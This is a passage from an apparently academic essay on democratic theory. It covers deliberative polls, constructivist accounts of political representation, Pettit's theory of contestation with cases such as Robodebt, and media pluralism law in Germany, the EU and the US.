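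The method assumes that an uninformed person who learned more would think like an informed person of the same income, sex, race and so on. But people who follow politics may differ from others in ways the survey does not record. The circularity problem raises a worse difficulty, because people get much of their political knowledge from politicians and the news. When all the main parties agree, Zaller's model implies that the most attentive citizens are the most likely to adopt their leaders' position. Setting everyone's knowledge to the maximum could then estimate what the public would think if everyone had listened more closely to their leaders. That estimate might be further than the original poll from *b*, the opinion people would hold without their rulers' influence.

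### Deliberative polls

The American political scientist James Fishkin proposed changing what people hear before they answer a poll. His Deliberative Poll uses a *mini-public*, a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who study and discuss an issue before giving a judgement. Participants answer the same questions before and after a weekend of briefing and debate, as in the polls that List and colleagues studied. Each part of the design addresses a different source of influence on their answers.

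The organizers survey the random sample before inviting its members, so they can check whether those who attend differ from those who don't. To counter one-sided information, the briefing gives the best case for and against each option, and an advisory group whose members hold opposing views usually vets it. Participants meet in small moderated groups and agree on questions for experts who disagree with each other. They give their final answers in private, so nobody has to join a consensus. A control group answers both surveys without attending, so the organizers can separate the effect of the weekend from that of events in the news.

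Asking people to think is apparently not enough on its own. Zaller and Feldman expected respondents who discussed an issue before answering to give more reliable answers, but they did not. This result fits Tappin and McKay's finding that information weakened party cues while mental effort alone did not.

The best-known recent example is America in One Room, which brought together 523 registered voters near Dallas in September 2019 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Another 844 people served as a control group. Fishkin and colleagues (2021) reported that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the issues that had divided them most. Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn child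 a government bond fell from 62% to 21%.

These changes are much larger than the effects of letters or party cues, and they went against the initial views of each party's voters. They suggest that many of those views depended on not having heard the other side. But people who accept an invitation to spend a weekend on politics may be unusually open to argument, and a control group drawn from the wider public can't fully correct for that.

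In a follow-up, Fishkin and colleagues (2024) found that participants still differed from the control group about a year later, both in how they intended to vote and in how they voted in 2020. They attribute this to greater political engagement. Later versions of America in One Room moved online, where software can moderate the small groups, making it cheaper to involve many more citizens. Nearly 1,000 people took part in one on climate and energy in 2021.

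### Who is bound by the changed opinion

If a weekend of deliberation changes participants' minds, they no longer think like the people they were chosen to represent. The sample may still match the population in age, income and party, but most Republicans who did not attend the event near Dallas had not changed their view of immigration. A legislator would therefore be wrong to cite the 40% as the opinion of Republican voters.

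Lafont (2020), in *Democracy without Shortcuts*, makes this a general objection to letting such groups decide. She thinks citizens govern themselves only if they can see the laws as their own, which requires persuading them, and that "there are no shortcuts to make a political community better than its members". If such a group decided, the rest of the public would have to defer blindly to conclusions it had not reached. A citizen who did not take part could not even assume that she would have agreed with the majority, because there is almost always a minority, which she might have joined.

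Fishkin and Mansbridge (2017), in *Introduction*, reply that the mini-public has a different kind of authority. If its members are representative and the conditions are good, its conclusions show what the whole public would think under similar conditions. They ask why citizens who accept majority decisions made without deliberation should not also take seriously the view of a majority that has deliberated. They also suggest that elected officials could delegate some decisions to such groups.

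This is a good argument for listening to a mini-public, but a weaker one for obeying it. People on the losing side of an ordinary election had a vote, whereas people not drawn for the mini-public had only a chance of getting one. It helps if elected officials delegate the decision, since voters can remove them, but this also lets officials choose which decisions to delegate.

The public can instead make the final decision. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 citizens proposed a new electoral system in 2004. The proposal won 58% of the vote in a referendum the next year but needed 60%, and voters clearly rejected it in a second referendum in 2009. In both places the assembly's recommendation was advisory, and voters who had not attended could reject it.

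Lafont's objection concerns what happens after the weekend, but the organizers control the options, the experts and the briefing before it begins. Fishkin relies on rival advocates to check the materials. They should catch a slanted sentence, but may overlook a question that none of them wants to raise. Deliberative Polls normally give everyone the same briefing. A split-ballot version could instead give each half of the sample a briefing written by different people. If both halves reached similar conclusions, the organizers' choices would matter less than critics fear.

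Inequality between participants may be a smaller problem than Lynn Sanders expected. According to Fishkin and Mansbridge, Alice Siu analyzed Deliberative Polls and found far less distortion than critics had predicted. But they also noted that nobody had yet compared different designs systematically.

The hardest case is a sponsor whom the participants cannot vote out. Some local authorities in China have used randomly selected mini-publics to help decide on budgets and other local matters. In an essay that Fishkin and Mansbridge introduce, Baogang He and Mark Warren ask whether this will lead towards democracy or merely legitimize the existing rulers. The participants may have real influence over which road gets built, but they formed their opinions under a censored press, and they will not learn what was censored from two days of balanced briefing on roads.

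## Representatives who help to create the groups they speak for

Deliberative Polls take as given the groups their participants belong to. Some political theorists, called *constructivists*, argue that representatives help to create these groups. Pensioners or taxpayers, for example, may not see themselves as having common demands until somebody claims to speak for them. That seems to make the circularity problem worse, since leaders may influence who people think they are as well as what they want. Yet many constructivists regard this as a normal part of democracy.

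### Pitkin's worry about representation in reverse

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin defined representing as acting in people's interests in a way that is responsive to them. In *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, Fossen quotes her view that the representative must be responsive to the person represented "rather than the other way around".

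Pitkin was thinking partly of fascism. Fascist theorists claimed that a leader represents his people when their wills agree, and did not care whether he had changed his will to match theirs or changed theirs to match his. By that standard, a dictator with effective propaganda would count as an excellent representative. Pitkin thought a government should always be ready to respond to its people and should have good reasons when it went against their wishes, though she did not expect it to obey every passing opinion.

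Leaders can influence voters in ordinary elections too. *Rethinking Representation* (Mansbridge 2003) contrasts *promissory* representation, in which voters choose a candidate for her promises and later check whether she kept them, with *anticipatory* representation, in which she tries to please the voters she expects to face at the next election. Suppose that 40% of a city's voters favour a road toll, and the mayor expects 55% to favour it by the time she stands again. She drops the toll if she only wants to follow the voters who elected her, but introduces it if she is thinking of the next election.

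The mayor also has a reason to make her forecast come true. Drivers may change their minds because traffic eases or because she publishes misleading traffic figures, and the election result could be the same either way. Checking whether she kept her promises will not show which happened. Mansbridge therefore looks at the quality of communication between representatives and voters during the term, and at whether the wider political system helps voters to learn.

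### The parts of a claim to represent

The political theorist Michael Saward went further in *The Representative Claim* (2010), treating representation as something people do by making claims, which others accept or reject. The table applies the five parts of a claim to Occupy Wall Street, whose activists camped in a New York park in 2011 under the slogan "We are the 99%".

| Part | Meaning | Occupy Wall Street |
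|---|---|---|
| Maker | Whoever puts the claim forward | Activists who spread the slogan |
| Subject | Whoever the maker presents as the representative | The movement |
| Object | The represented, as the claim describes them | "The 99%", whom inequality deprives of money and political power |
| Referent | The same people, however anyone describes them | Americans outside the richest 1%, from cleaners to surgeons |
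| Audience | People who hear the claim and may accept it | Passers-by, television viewers, possible recruits |

Constructivists are most interested in the gap between the referent and the object. Cleaners and surgeons existed before Occupy began in 2011, but probably few thought of themselves as one group. Occupy's members called their movement leaderless, but the political theorist Lisa Disch argues in an interview with Democracy Paradox, *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), that they still represented people because they drew a picture of the world and recruited others into it.

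Disch also calls the slogan empirically false, because people in rich countries are not among the world's poorest 99%. But if the slogan refers to Americans, the number is true by definition, though it is doubtful whether a cleaner and a surgeon want the same things.

Fossen thinks that Saward's scheme mixes two meanings of "represent". A lawyer represents her client by acting for him. She also represents him *as* an innocent bystander by portraying him that way to the jury. Separating the two meanings makes it easier to see what a critic is disputing. A critic of Occupy could ask what right it had to speak for others, deny belonging to the 99%, or accept belonging but reject the movement's account of what the 99% wanted. Some conservatives replied "We are the 53%", meaning the share of households that paid federal income tax, and so offered their audience a rival group to join.

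Saward's scheme also covers unelected people. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008), in *Discursive Representation*, quote the singer Bono as saying that he represented many people in Africa who had "no voice at all". His audience was largely politicians and voters in rich countries. Their acceptance gave him influence, but it didn't show that any African agreed with him. The scheme describes how such a claim works but doesn't establish whether it is democratic.

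### Disch's change of standard

Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, offers a way to judge such representation. She begins with what she calls the dilemma of democratic competence. Research on public opinion suggests that citizens can form reasonable preferences when politicians show them what is at stake and who supports each side. But politicians do this to win power, so the context that lets citizens form preferences also exposes them to manipulation. Party cues, for example, can both inform and mislead.

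Disch faults what theorists expect of democracy. They expect representatives to respond to what citizens want, a standard she calls the *bedrock norm*. In a passage that appears in Democracy Paradox's *Is Representation Democratic?*, she points out that this norm assumes citizens "form and fix their preferences prior to engaging with political institutions". Few citizens do. Most have only a rough idea of what they want from health care until a campaign offers them a slogan such as "Medicare for All", from which they also learn what the fight is about. If democracy requires citizens to form their preferences before politics, every mass democracy fails, and the standard cannot distinguish the better ones from the worse.

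The underlying difficulty, which she calls the *constituency paradox*, is that representation has to start from groups and interests that take shape only through representation. People also want to control their representatives, which conflicts with their wish for representatives to come up with ideas that nobody had asked for.

Disch's position is more radical than those in earlier sections. Lukes looked for indirect evidence of *b*, what the public would want without its rulers' influence, and Manin tried to do without *b*. If Disch is right, *b* often does not exist, so the share of *b* in policy is undefined rather than hard to measure.

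Disch, in *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox*, asks how anyone can tell whether representation is working well if representatives help to create the groups they speak for. Her answer is *reflexivity*, the capacity of a political system to expose its representatives' claims to challenge and revision. Because reflexivity belongs to the system as a whole, a single leader may be stubborn and one-sided, provided that others can answer that leader and be heard.

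An invented example shows how this could work without *b*. Suppose that public opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1, is simply the average of the claims people hear, weighted by the attention each one gets. Two parties at 0.6 and 0.8 share the attention equally, so opinion is 0.7, and further debate between them leaves it there. If a newcomer at 0 wins a fifth of the attention, opinion falls to

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.56

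In this example the public has no preference until somebody makes a claim, so neither 0.7 nor 0.56 is what it "really" wants. But if the two parties had kept the newcomer off the air, a critic could still object that 0.7 depended on silencing the newcomer.

### Leaded petrol and the Iraq war

To be reflexive in practice, a system seems to need at least four things: rival representatives who can reach the public, ways for the represented to object even if they are poor or unorganized, facts that critics can check without relying on the person making the claim, and objections that can change a decision before it is too late.

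One of Disch's examples meets the requirements fairly well. In the 1970s Americans were not demanding unleaded petrol. Others, she says, thought of it for them and got them to pay more for it. This looks like representation in reverse, but the policy faced serious opposition. Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, challenged the limits in court, won at first, but lost on rehearing in 1976. In 1982 Ronald Reagan's administration considered relaxing the limits. Health experts objected, and could point to a national survey showing that lead in people's blood had fallen as petrol contained less of it. The government tightened the limits instead. The case is weakest on the second requirement, since the children most at risk depended on others to speak for them.

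Her example of failure is the case for invading Iraq in 2003. She relies on a 2005 article by the journalist Mark Danner, who argued that American and British leaders had already decided on war when they described weapons inspections and an ultimatum to Saddam Hussein as steps towards a decision. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, denied having decided so early. In 2016 Britain's official inquiry concluded that his government had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options.

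Huge crowds marched against the war, and some parties opposed it. But if Danner is right, people were arguing about what the inspectors might find when the decision no longer depended on it. The leaks and inquiries that exposed this came after the invasion. A defender of the system could still cite them as proof that it was reflexive, so the fourth requirement has to be strict about when such exposure happens.

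### Telling mobilization from manipulation

Disch wants representatives to *mobilize* people, which means drawing them into politics by giving them a cause and allies. Critics doubt that she can distinguish this from manipulation. Ballacci, in *Constructivist Representation and Democracy*, describes a "normative deadlock" in which constructivism seems to confirm the elitist view that voters' preferences cannot be understood apart from the manoeuvres of elites. Schumpeter held roughly this view, and it led him to give up the idea of a popular will.

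In the 2022 interview, Disch says that she will tolerate more of what looks like manipulation than an idealist would, because large numbers of people rarely organize themselves, and those most likely to do so are the rich when they think their property is under threat. If leaders could not suggest demands to anyone, politics would be left largely to people who need no encouragement to organize. She still considers the Iraq case manipulation, because the leaders pretended to investigate when they had already fixed the outcome.

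By this standard the Hungarian vote on Ukraine was also manipulative, since the government said that the result would determine a position it had already made clear. We can judge this without knowing what Hungarians wanted beforehand. But Disch adds that the pretence over Iraq made people agree to a war they might not otherwise have thought worth the money or lives. This is a claim about what people would have wanted without the pretence, and her theory was supposed to avoid such claims. It is still easier to defend than a claim about *b*, because we only have to imagine removing one deception and leaving every other influence in place.

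Openly one-sided campaigns fall outside her line and are judged by the test of reflexivity, which depends on whether opponents have comparable means to reply. Disch's *Making Constituencies* (2021) treats voter manipulation as a less serious threat than many scholars suppose. She is more worried about a picture of America that partisans use to rally supporters, in which the country is sorted into camps too deeply rooted to change. People who believe it have little reason to look for new allies. In the interview she favours ranked-choice voting, partly because it lets candidates ask their rivals' supporters for a second preference.

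Rubinelli (2023), in the review *Lisa Jane Disch*, finds that Disch's book is ambiguous about whether representatives create constituencies or activate people who already have something in common. If representatives created constituencies entirely, it would be hard to explain why some appeals fail. For example, a party for the elderly may win no votes because old people do not recognize themselves in its description. "Activate" is therefore the more plausible word, but it means that people bring something of their own to politics, so a weak form of *b* returns.

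### Where the standard comes from

Rubinelli also asks how Disch can call any way of dividing the public bad. If representation produces all our political values, it must have produced the values we use to criticize it. Reflexivity seems to provide a standard, but it needs a justification too. If challenges are valuable because they reveal what people truly want, then people must have a will that exists before representation. If they are valuable because people deserve an answer from their representatives, the authority of that principle must also come from outside representation.

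Disch appears to accept something like the second alternative. She admits to a "faith" that more participation is better and that people who hear many messages think more deeply. Her position need not be circular, because she does not rely on public opinion to justify the rule that leaders must face challenges. But it limits her constructivism. If leaders persuaded the public to welcome the silencing of critics, she would have to call the system undemocratic even though everyone agreed to it.

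Fossen finds a better reason for the rule in Pitkin. On Fossen's reading, Pitkin holds that a representative must be able to justify her actions in terms of the interests of the people she represents, while they need not justify theirs to her in terms of hers. Disch instead reads Pitkin as saying that influence must run only from citizens to representatives. On Fossen's reading, a representative may change how her constituents see their interests, but neither side has final authority over what those interests are. A representative who ignores criticism is serving her own idea of her constituents, so representing them requires openness to challenge. This reading removes much of the disagreement between Pitkin and Disch, but it does not identify anyone's interests, so disputes about them remain open. The philosopher Philip Pettit centres his theory of legitimacy on a similar power to challenge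 decisions.

### When earlier claims have formed the audience

All this depends on an audience that can judge representatives' claims, and earlier claims helped to form that audience. Fossen imagines a timid king who sees a portrait of himself looking majestic, gains confidence and becomes majestic. The portrait is now accurate, but only because he believed it. Similarly, people who accept that they belong to the 99% may begin to vote together, which makes the slogan more accurate. Their acceptance is then poor evidence that the slogan was accurate from the start.

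Disch relies on people hearing many messages to keep this from going wrong. Chong and Druckman's framing experiments give her some support. But in the example above, an audience used to hearing only 0.6 and 0.8 might ignore a newcomer at 0 even without censorship. Occupy and Black Lives Matter show that outsiders can sometimes win attention, but we can't tell from them how many other outsiders failed, because few people heard of the ones who did.

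Disch therefore rejects most of the complaint about *tainted origin*. She does not think a leader's influence discredits an opinion, although deception about how a decision is made can. She cannot dismiss *control by an interested agent*, because anyone who could silence all rivals would end reflexivity. The *loss of an independent check* is the hardest objection for her to answer, since leaders may have shaped the people who are supposed to raise objections.

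*Is Representation Democratic?* gives the example of Donald Trump, who repeatedly claimed that the 2020 election had been stolen. His supporters came to expect him to act on their worries about election integrity, and Republicans demanded new voting laws. A politician who supported those laws could accurately say he was responding to his voters. If such laws make voting harder, they also weaken the public's easiest way to object.

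When Disch was asked on Democracy Paradox how people can correct anti-democratic leaders, she called the question "kind of a stumper". The best example she could offer was Flint, Michigan, where residents, black churches and citizen scientists forced the country to notice that the city's water was poisoning people. She thought this was an amazing example of democracy, but could not imagine anyone in Flint thinking it was worth being poisoned for.

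## Contestation: legitimacy from the power to challenge decisions

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a government has a right to rule only if people have a regular and effective way to challenge what it does. On this view, a critic can ask whether the people affected by a decision could object and get it changed, without having to find out who shaped the opinion behind it. The question applies to cases like Flint, where people had to fight to get officials to act on their poisoned water.

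### The kindly master

Pettit starts from the Roman idea of *freedom as non-domination*, which means not being subject to another's will. The Romans considered a slave unfree even if his kind master never gave him an unwelcome order, because he could do as he liked only while his master let him. The same slave would be free if freedom only meant that nobody interferes with you, a view that Pettit (2015), in *Three Mistakes about Democracy*, attributes to Jeremy Bentham and Isaiah Berlin. Interference without domination is also possible, as when Ulysses' sailors tied him to the mast on his instructions.

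In the eighteenth century the mathematician Richard Price used this idea to defend the American colonists. He wrote that people under a master's power are not free, "however equitably and kindly they may be treated". John Lind, a friend of Bentham's, replied that British laws coerced the British too, so the colonists had no special grievance. Lind left out that the colonists had no control over those laws.

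Every state coerces its people through laws and taxes, so even one that governs well may dominate them as a kindly master would. Pettit's *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* therefore rejects theories that base a state's legitimacy on its benefits or merits. Schumpeter admired Napoleon's agreement with the pope because it pleased almost everyone, but on this view it would not have given Napoleon a right to rule. Pettit's *On the People's Terms* (2012) holds that coercion does not dominate people if they share equally in controlling those who exercise it.

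### Authors and editors

Rousseau thought that people control the law when it expresses their general will. Pettit doubts that millions of people can have a collective will, because they would have to act as a single agent. In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), he proposes that government should instead follow the reasons that people in a society accept as relevant when they argue about policy. For example, "This will make life difficult for people in rural areas" is such a reason, even for those who think other reasons outweigh it, while "This will help my friends" is not.

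A government can make two kinds of error. A *false negative* is overlooking a policy that shared reasons support, and a *false positive* is adopting one that they don't support. Elections reduce false negatives, because candidates compete to find proposals that people will like. But a majority can also use elections to serve itself, and well-connected people can get their way out of public view. To guard against false positives, people need the power to challenge decisions, which lets them edit the laws that they indirectly write through elections.

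A newspaper editor can reject or change an article, which Pettit calls *interventional* control. She has *inhibitory* control when writers tone down their work because they expect her to object. She also has *virtual* control over articles she leaves alone, since she could have stopped them. Virtual control resembles Ingham's popular control, because both depend on what would happen if people wanted something else. Virtual control is the easiest of the three to overestimate, since an editor who approves everything may be satisfied with the articles or may have learned her standards from the writers.

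In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit set out what effective contestation requires. Officials must base their decisions on reasons that they make public, or critics will have nothing to dispute. Every group must have a channel for its objections, and the body that hears them must be impartial and able to change the result. Some challenges will still fail. *The General Will, the Common Good, and a Democracy of Standards* (Pettit 2019) suggests that someone who loses should be able to regard it as tough luck. For example, a woman who fails to stop an airport near her home may be unhappy, but she should have no reason to think that officials favoured other people over her.

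### A debt letter in Australia

Between 2016 and 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government told hundreds of thousands of people that it had overpaid them welfare benefits. It took each person's annual income from tax records and assumed they had earned it evenly over the year. If a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits, the government would assume she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights for which she had correctly reported earning nothing. She would then have to disprove the debt.

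She could appeal to a tribunal. From 2017, some of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal against these rulings. The tribunal did not publish them, so other people who got letters did not hear of them, and the scheme continued.

She could also complain to the ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against government. His office looked into the scheme in 2017 and recommended improvements, but did not find it unlawful. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office.

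Journalists and an online protest campaign, #NotMyDebt, collected people's stories. Others could learn from these that their own letter was not an isolated mistake. The commission found that the minister in charge had used information about welfare recipients in the media to discourage criticism, and called this an abuse of power.

In 2019, legal aid lawyers brought two women's cases to the Federal Court. The government cancelled the first woman's debt before the court could rule on the scheme. That November, it conceded in the second case that the debt was unlawful. It later repaid hundreds of millions of dollars.

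More than two and a half years had passed since the first tribunal rulings, and voters had re-elected the government in the meantime. The women did not need to persuade a majority of voters, which gives contestation a considerable advantage over most of the answers in earlier sections. A government that has won over nearly everybody can still lose a case to one person, so contestation can provide an independent check even when public opinion does not. But the women had a letter demanding a definite sum, a law to compare it with and a free lawyer. People with vaguer complaints have a much harder time.

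### Influence with a direction

In his later work, Pettit argues that democracy requires more than channels for complaint. People must have an equally shared influence over government, and that influence must push policy in a direction they all find acceptable. Pettit illustrates the second requirement with someone who stands at a busy junction and pretends to direct the traffic. Some drivers obey him and others don't, so he has influence but no control, whereas a police officer could direct the cars as she intended. Pettit thinks voters in Schumpeter's theory of democracy likewise have influence without control. If Achen and Bartels are right that luck decides close elections, many voters today are in the same position.

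The direction is supposed to come from how people argue. In what Pettit calls the *acceptability game*, people must defend their proposals with reasons that everyone regards as relevant, whereas a buyer and a seller haggling over a price need only offer enough to get the other to accept. If several proposals pass, people choose between them by a method they can defend in the same way, such as a vote or a coin toss. Over time this practice rules out many policies, although nobody may be aiming at that result. Pettit compares it to a market, where shoppers who only want a bargain help keep prices competitive.

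He calls the result a *democracy of standards*. The people control government much as a cowboy controls cattle by riding behind them, ready to act if one strays. The cowboy does nothing most of the time, and similarly, most bad policies never come up because everyone finds them unthinkable.

In *Democracy Before, In, and After Schumpeter* (2017), Pettit concedes to Schumpeter that people's preferences are "too messy and too manipulable" for mass democracy to carry out a common will. He hopes that constitutional limits and the power to challenge decisions can still hold governments to community standards. His theory can therefore survive most of the evidence on party cues and framing, provided community standards are harder to manipulate than preferences.

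The French historian Pierre Rosanvallon made a related argument in *Counter-Democracy* (2006), that citizens also act democratically when they express distrust of their rulers by overseeing them, blocking their decisions and judging their conduct. Oversight includes the work of journalists, campaigning groups and independent agencies between elections. He worried that these powers could become merely destructive, because it is easier to unite people against a policy than in favour of one.

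### What people have learned to accept

Standards come from public debate, in which rulers take a large part. Pettit expects shared standards to affect government unless lobby groups gain hidden or deceptive influence over those in power. But the circularity problem also concerns influence over the public.

The first section's model shows how contestation could fail. Suppose people challenge a policy only when it is at least 0.10 away from what they want. In the rows where the rulers' influence is 0 or 0.5, the gap is 0.20 or 0.17, so people object. In the bottom row, where influence is 0.9, the gap is only 0.07 and nobody objects, although policy is furthest from what the public would have wanted without its rulers' influence. The gap in that row starts at 0.20 and doesn't fall below 0.10 until the sixth policy, so people have some time to object before they no longer want to. This is an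 example of Lukes's third dimension of power, which would leave an editor with nothing to correct.

When a person does object, the hearing may judge the objection by the same standards. Homer Plessy challenged a Louisiana law that segregated railway carriages, and in 1896 he lost in the US Supreme Court by seven votes to one. The majority held that legislators could take account of the people's "established usages, customs, and traditions". Plessy was able to dispute the public reasons for the law before a court that could strike it down. He lost partly because the court judged segregation by customs that white rule had helped to form.

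Pettit could answer that he expects sound standards only in a society that recognizes all its citizens as equals, which Louisiana did not. I find this reasonable, but we still have to decide what counts as recognizing citizens as equals. The majority judges claimed that requiring separate carriages did not treat anyone as inferior. To reject their claim, we need a view of equality that does not depend on what most people at the time accepted. The court ruled against school segregation in 1954, so repeated challenges can help to change standards, though here it took 58 years.

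Contestation is worst at detecting slow changes that everybody shares. If ten years of news coverage lead people to worry more about defence and less about pollution, nobody has a decision to appeal against, and few people would think that anything had happened to them. A sudden loss to an organized group, such as the closure of a hospital, is much easier to detect because the members know what they had and whom to blame.

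Political parties may help people notice less obvious harms. *Political Parties and Republican Democracy* argues that republican theorists have underrated parties, which are essential both to contestation and to the formation of interests. This is plausible, but it means that citizens learn what to object to partly from the parties that help make the decisions they contest.

### Who can afford to object

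A right to object is more useful to people with money, time and contacts. Dzoba argues in *Guarding Against Imperium* that Pettit underrates both unequal influence among citizens and the gap in power between citizens and legislators.

Pettit notes that a small group with a lot to lose will organize more easily than a large group whose members each have a little to gain, and concludes that lobbying distorts policy. Legal challenges distort policy for the same reason. Suppose an airport charge costs a million passengers £5 each and earns 500 shop owners £4,000 each. The passengers lose £5 million in total and the owners gain £2 million. No passenger will go to court over £5, but if the government tries to abolish the charge, the owners can easily afford to challenge the decision in court.

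Pettit replies that good rules make many challenges unnecessary. Newspapers give writers guidelines so that editors need not correct every article, and a state can similarly prevent abuses through constitutional limits, public consultation, and independent auditors and statisticians. This helps people who would never sue. But well-funded groups are also better at answering consultations, and they keep that advantage unless officials seek out everyone else.

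White (2014) thinks capitalist societies are always at risk of oligarchy, or rule by the rich, and discusses John McCormick's "Machiavellian democracy" as one republican approach. McCormick proposed giving 51 ordinary Americans, chosen by lot and excluding the wealthy, the power to veto a limited number of decisions each year. They would not need to raise money or hire lawyers to be heard, but they could still fail to notice whatever the whole population had learned to accept.

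### Judges in place of majorities

Pettit wants to take some decisions away from politicians because they have an interest in manipulating opinion. One of his examples is the 1988 American presidential election. Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, had kept sentences fairly light, and the state's crime figures compared well with those elsewhere. His opponent, George Bush, drew attention to a terrible crime that Willie Horton had committed while on temporary release from prison, and presented Dukakis as soft on crime. Pettit would have a commission of experts and members of the public set sentencing guidelines. He suggests similar bodies to advise on prostitution and to check spending that favours marginal constituencies.

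In *Unpolitical Democracy* (2010), Nadia Urbinati objected that theories such as Pettit's and Rosanvallon's turn citizens into judges of politics instead of participants. She thinks these theories model democracy on impartial judgement and devalue the partisan disagreement that voting is meant to settle. Richard Bellamy opposes strong constitutional courts in *Political Constitutionalism* (2007). He argues that people reasonably disagree about what rights require, and so do judges, who also settle their disagreements by voting. He prefers to leave such questions to elected parliaments, where competing parties must win the support of citizens with equal votes.

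Pettit (2024) acknowledges that such checks can look like "sidelining the people in favor of an elite". He answers in *The what, the why and the how of democracy* (2025) that democracy means giving power to ordinary people, by whatever method works. Ancient Athens gave them power with hardly any elections, and people began to use "democracy" in a purely electoral sense only in the mid-nineteenth century. Hickey, in *Legitimacy—not Justice—and the Case for Judicial Review*, draws on republican ideas to defend courts without assuming that "judges know best".

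Pettit's case is strongest where politicians would otherwise judge their own cause, as when they draw their own constituency boundaries. It is weaker for sentencing and prostitution, where a commission would have to settle moral disagreements among citizens. Somebody would also have to decide which public anger is mere passion and which is a fair complaint. Voters angry about Horton's release may have been misled about crime in general, but they could still reasonably think the state should not have taken the risk.

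Pettit adds that parliament can keep ultimate control over unelected bodies while leaving their daily decisions alone. This reassures people who worry about unaccountable experts, but it also lets a determined government interfere with those bodies. After Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in 2010, it changed how parliament nominated judges to Hungary's Constitutional Court and enlarged the court from 11 members to 15. From 2012, Hungarians could no longer challenge a law in that court without showing that it affected them personally. A constitution that denied parliament control over the court might have prevented this, but it would have strengthened Bellamy's objection.

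## Media pluralism law and public service broadcasting

Citizens can contest a decision only if they hear about it, and most hear about it from the news. Democracies use four kinds of law to keep a single owner or the government from controlling the news.

| Tool | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership limits | Who controls outlets, and how many | Merger tests in Germany and the EU |
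| Duties of balance | What an outlet has to broadcast | The US Fairness Doctrine, until 1987 |
| Publicly funded media | Which outlets exist and who pays for them | The BBC; ARD and ZDF in Germany |
| Duties for platforms | How platforms rank and display other people's news | Germany's Interstate Media Treaty |

Ownership limits and balance rules cannot replace each other. Ten independent owners may all ignore the same story, and a station that must air both sides of every dispute still has one owner who decides which disputes to cover.

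### Limits on ownership

Konrad Adenauer, whose 1957 campaign Habermas criticized, tried to set up a television company under federal control. Germany's Constitutional Court stopped him in 1961, ruling that neither the state nor any single social group may control broadcasting. In 1981 it added that legislators who allow private stations must ensure diversity by law, since they could not rely on the market to provide it. In 1986 it accepted looser standards for private stations as long as public broadcasters served everyone with a full range of programmes. It still required legislators to stop anyone from gaining "dominant power over opinion".

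This resembles Ingham's dominating control, but the threshold in German law is much lower. The law presumes dominant power when a company's channels attract 30% of television viewing over a year. An early limit makes sense because an owner who could already give the public any opinion he liked could also persuade it to oppose the limit.

The rule is still in force. When the Italian group Media for Europe took over the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1 in 2025, the responsible commission found the group's new influence harmless, mainly because the takeover did not change ProSiebenSat.1's market position. That reasoning covers how much influence the channels have but not who holds it, which is what the objection about *control by an interested agent* concerns. CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism at the European University Institute, reports that Germany is now overhauling its media concentration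 law.

The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, requires every EU country to assess how large media mergers would affect pluralism and editorial independence. Ordinary competition law can miss these effects. The economist Andrea Prat explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* that a newspaper and a news channel hardly compete on price, so regulators concerned with prices would usually let them merge.

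Few countries apply the new test. In 2025, CMPF counted four that assessed media mergers separately from competition and 16 that looked only at competition. A European board of national regulators can also give opinions on mergers that affect the EU's internal market. Its first opinion, in April 2026, was on the sale of most of the Swiss publisher Ringier's Hungarian titles to Indamedia, a group close to Orbán's government. The opinion was negative, but the sale had taken place the year before.

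The publisher Rossel gained sole or joint control of every printed French-language daily in Belgium when it bought its competitor IPM. The board expressed concern but gave no formal opinion, because it considered the case essentially national. Belgium has no test of its own that meets the Act's standard, so nobody carried out the full assessment. According to Brooks (2026), summarizing a report by the campaign group Liberties, the EU's new media rules had negligible impact in 2025 because implementation was slow and often superficial.

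### Duties of balance

From 1949 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, required them to cover controversial public issues and to give opposing views a reasonable hearing. This *Fairness Doctrine* reached the Supreme Court through a case about a radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania. In 1964 a preacher on the station attacked Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a critical book about the Republican presidential candidate, Barry Goldwater. The station refused to give Cook free time to reply. In 1969 the court unanimously upheld his right to free reply time. It reasoned that there were too few frequencies for everyone, so the government could require those who held a frequency to let others speak, and that the rights of listeners came before those of broadcasters.

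The party in power could also use the doctrine against its opponents. The broadcaster Fred Friendly reported in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976) that Democrats, with whom Cook had worked, organized fairness complaints in the 1960s to make conservative programmes too expensive for stations to carry.

The FCC abandoned the fairness doctrine in 1987, arguing that it made stations avoid controversy. Ronald Reagan had vetoed a bill to write the doctrine into law. Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa (1997) found that news and talk formats grew from about 7% of AM radio stations in 1987 to about 28% in 1995. This fits the FCC's argument, but AM stations were also losing music listeners to FM, and much of the new talk was one-sided. A narrower rule that lets rival candidates claim equal time remains in force.

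### Duties for platforms

Search engines and social networks mostly carry news produced by others, so Germany's Interstate Media Treaty of 2020 regulates how they select it. A company with more than a million users a month in Germany must explain the main criteria that determine what people see. It may not systematically disadvantage journalistic sites without good reason, but it does not have to show anyone a balanced selection.

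An early dispute involved the government. In November 2020, under an agreement with the German health ministry, Google began displaying the ministry's articles on diseases in prominent boxes beside its search results. NetDoktor, a private health site, objected, and in February 2021 a Munich court stopped the arrangement, relying on competition law rather than the treaty.

The treaty is still in force, but it is doubtful how far Germany can enforce it against companies based in Ireland. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Austria could not impose general duties on platforms established in another member state. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires some transparency from platforms.

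### Counting owners and counting attention

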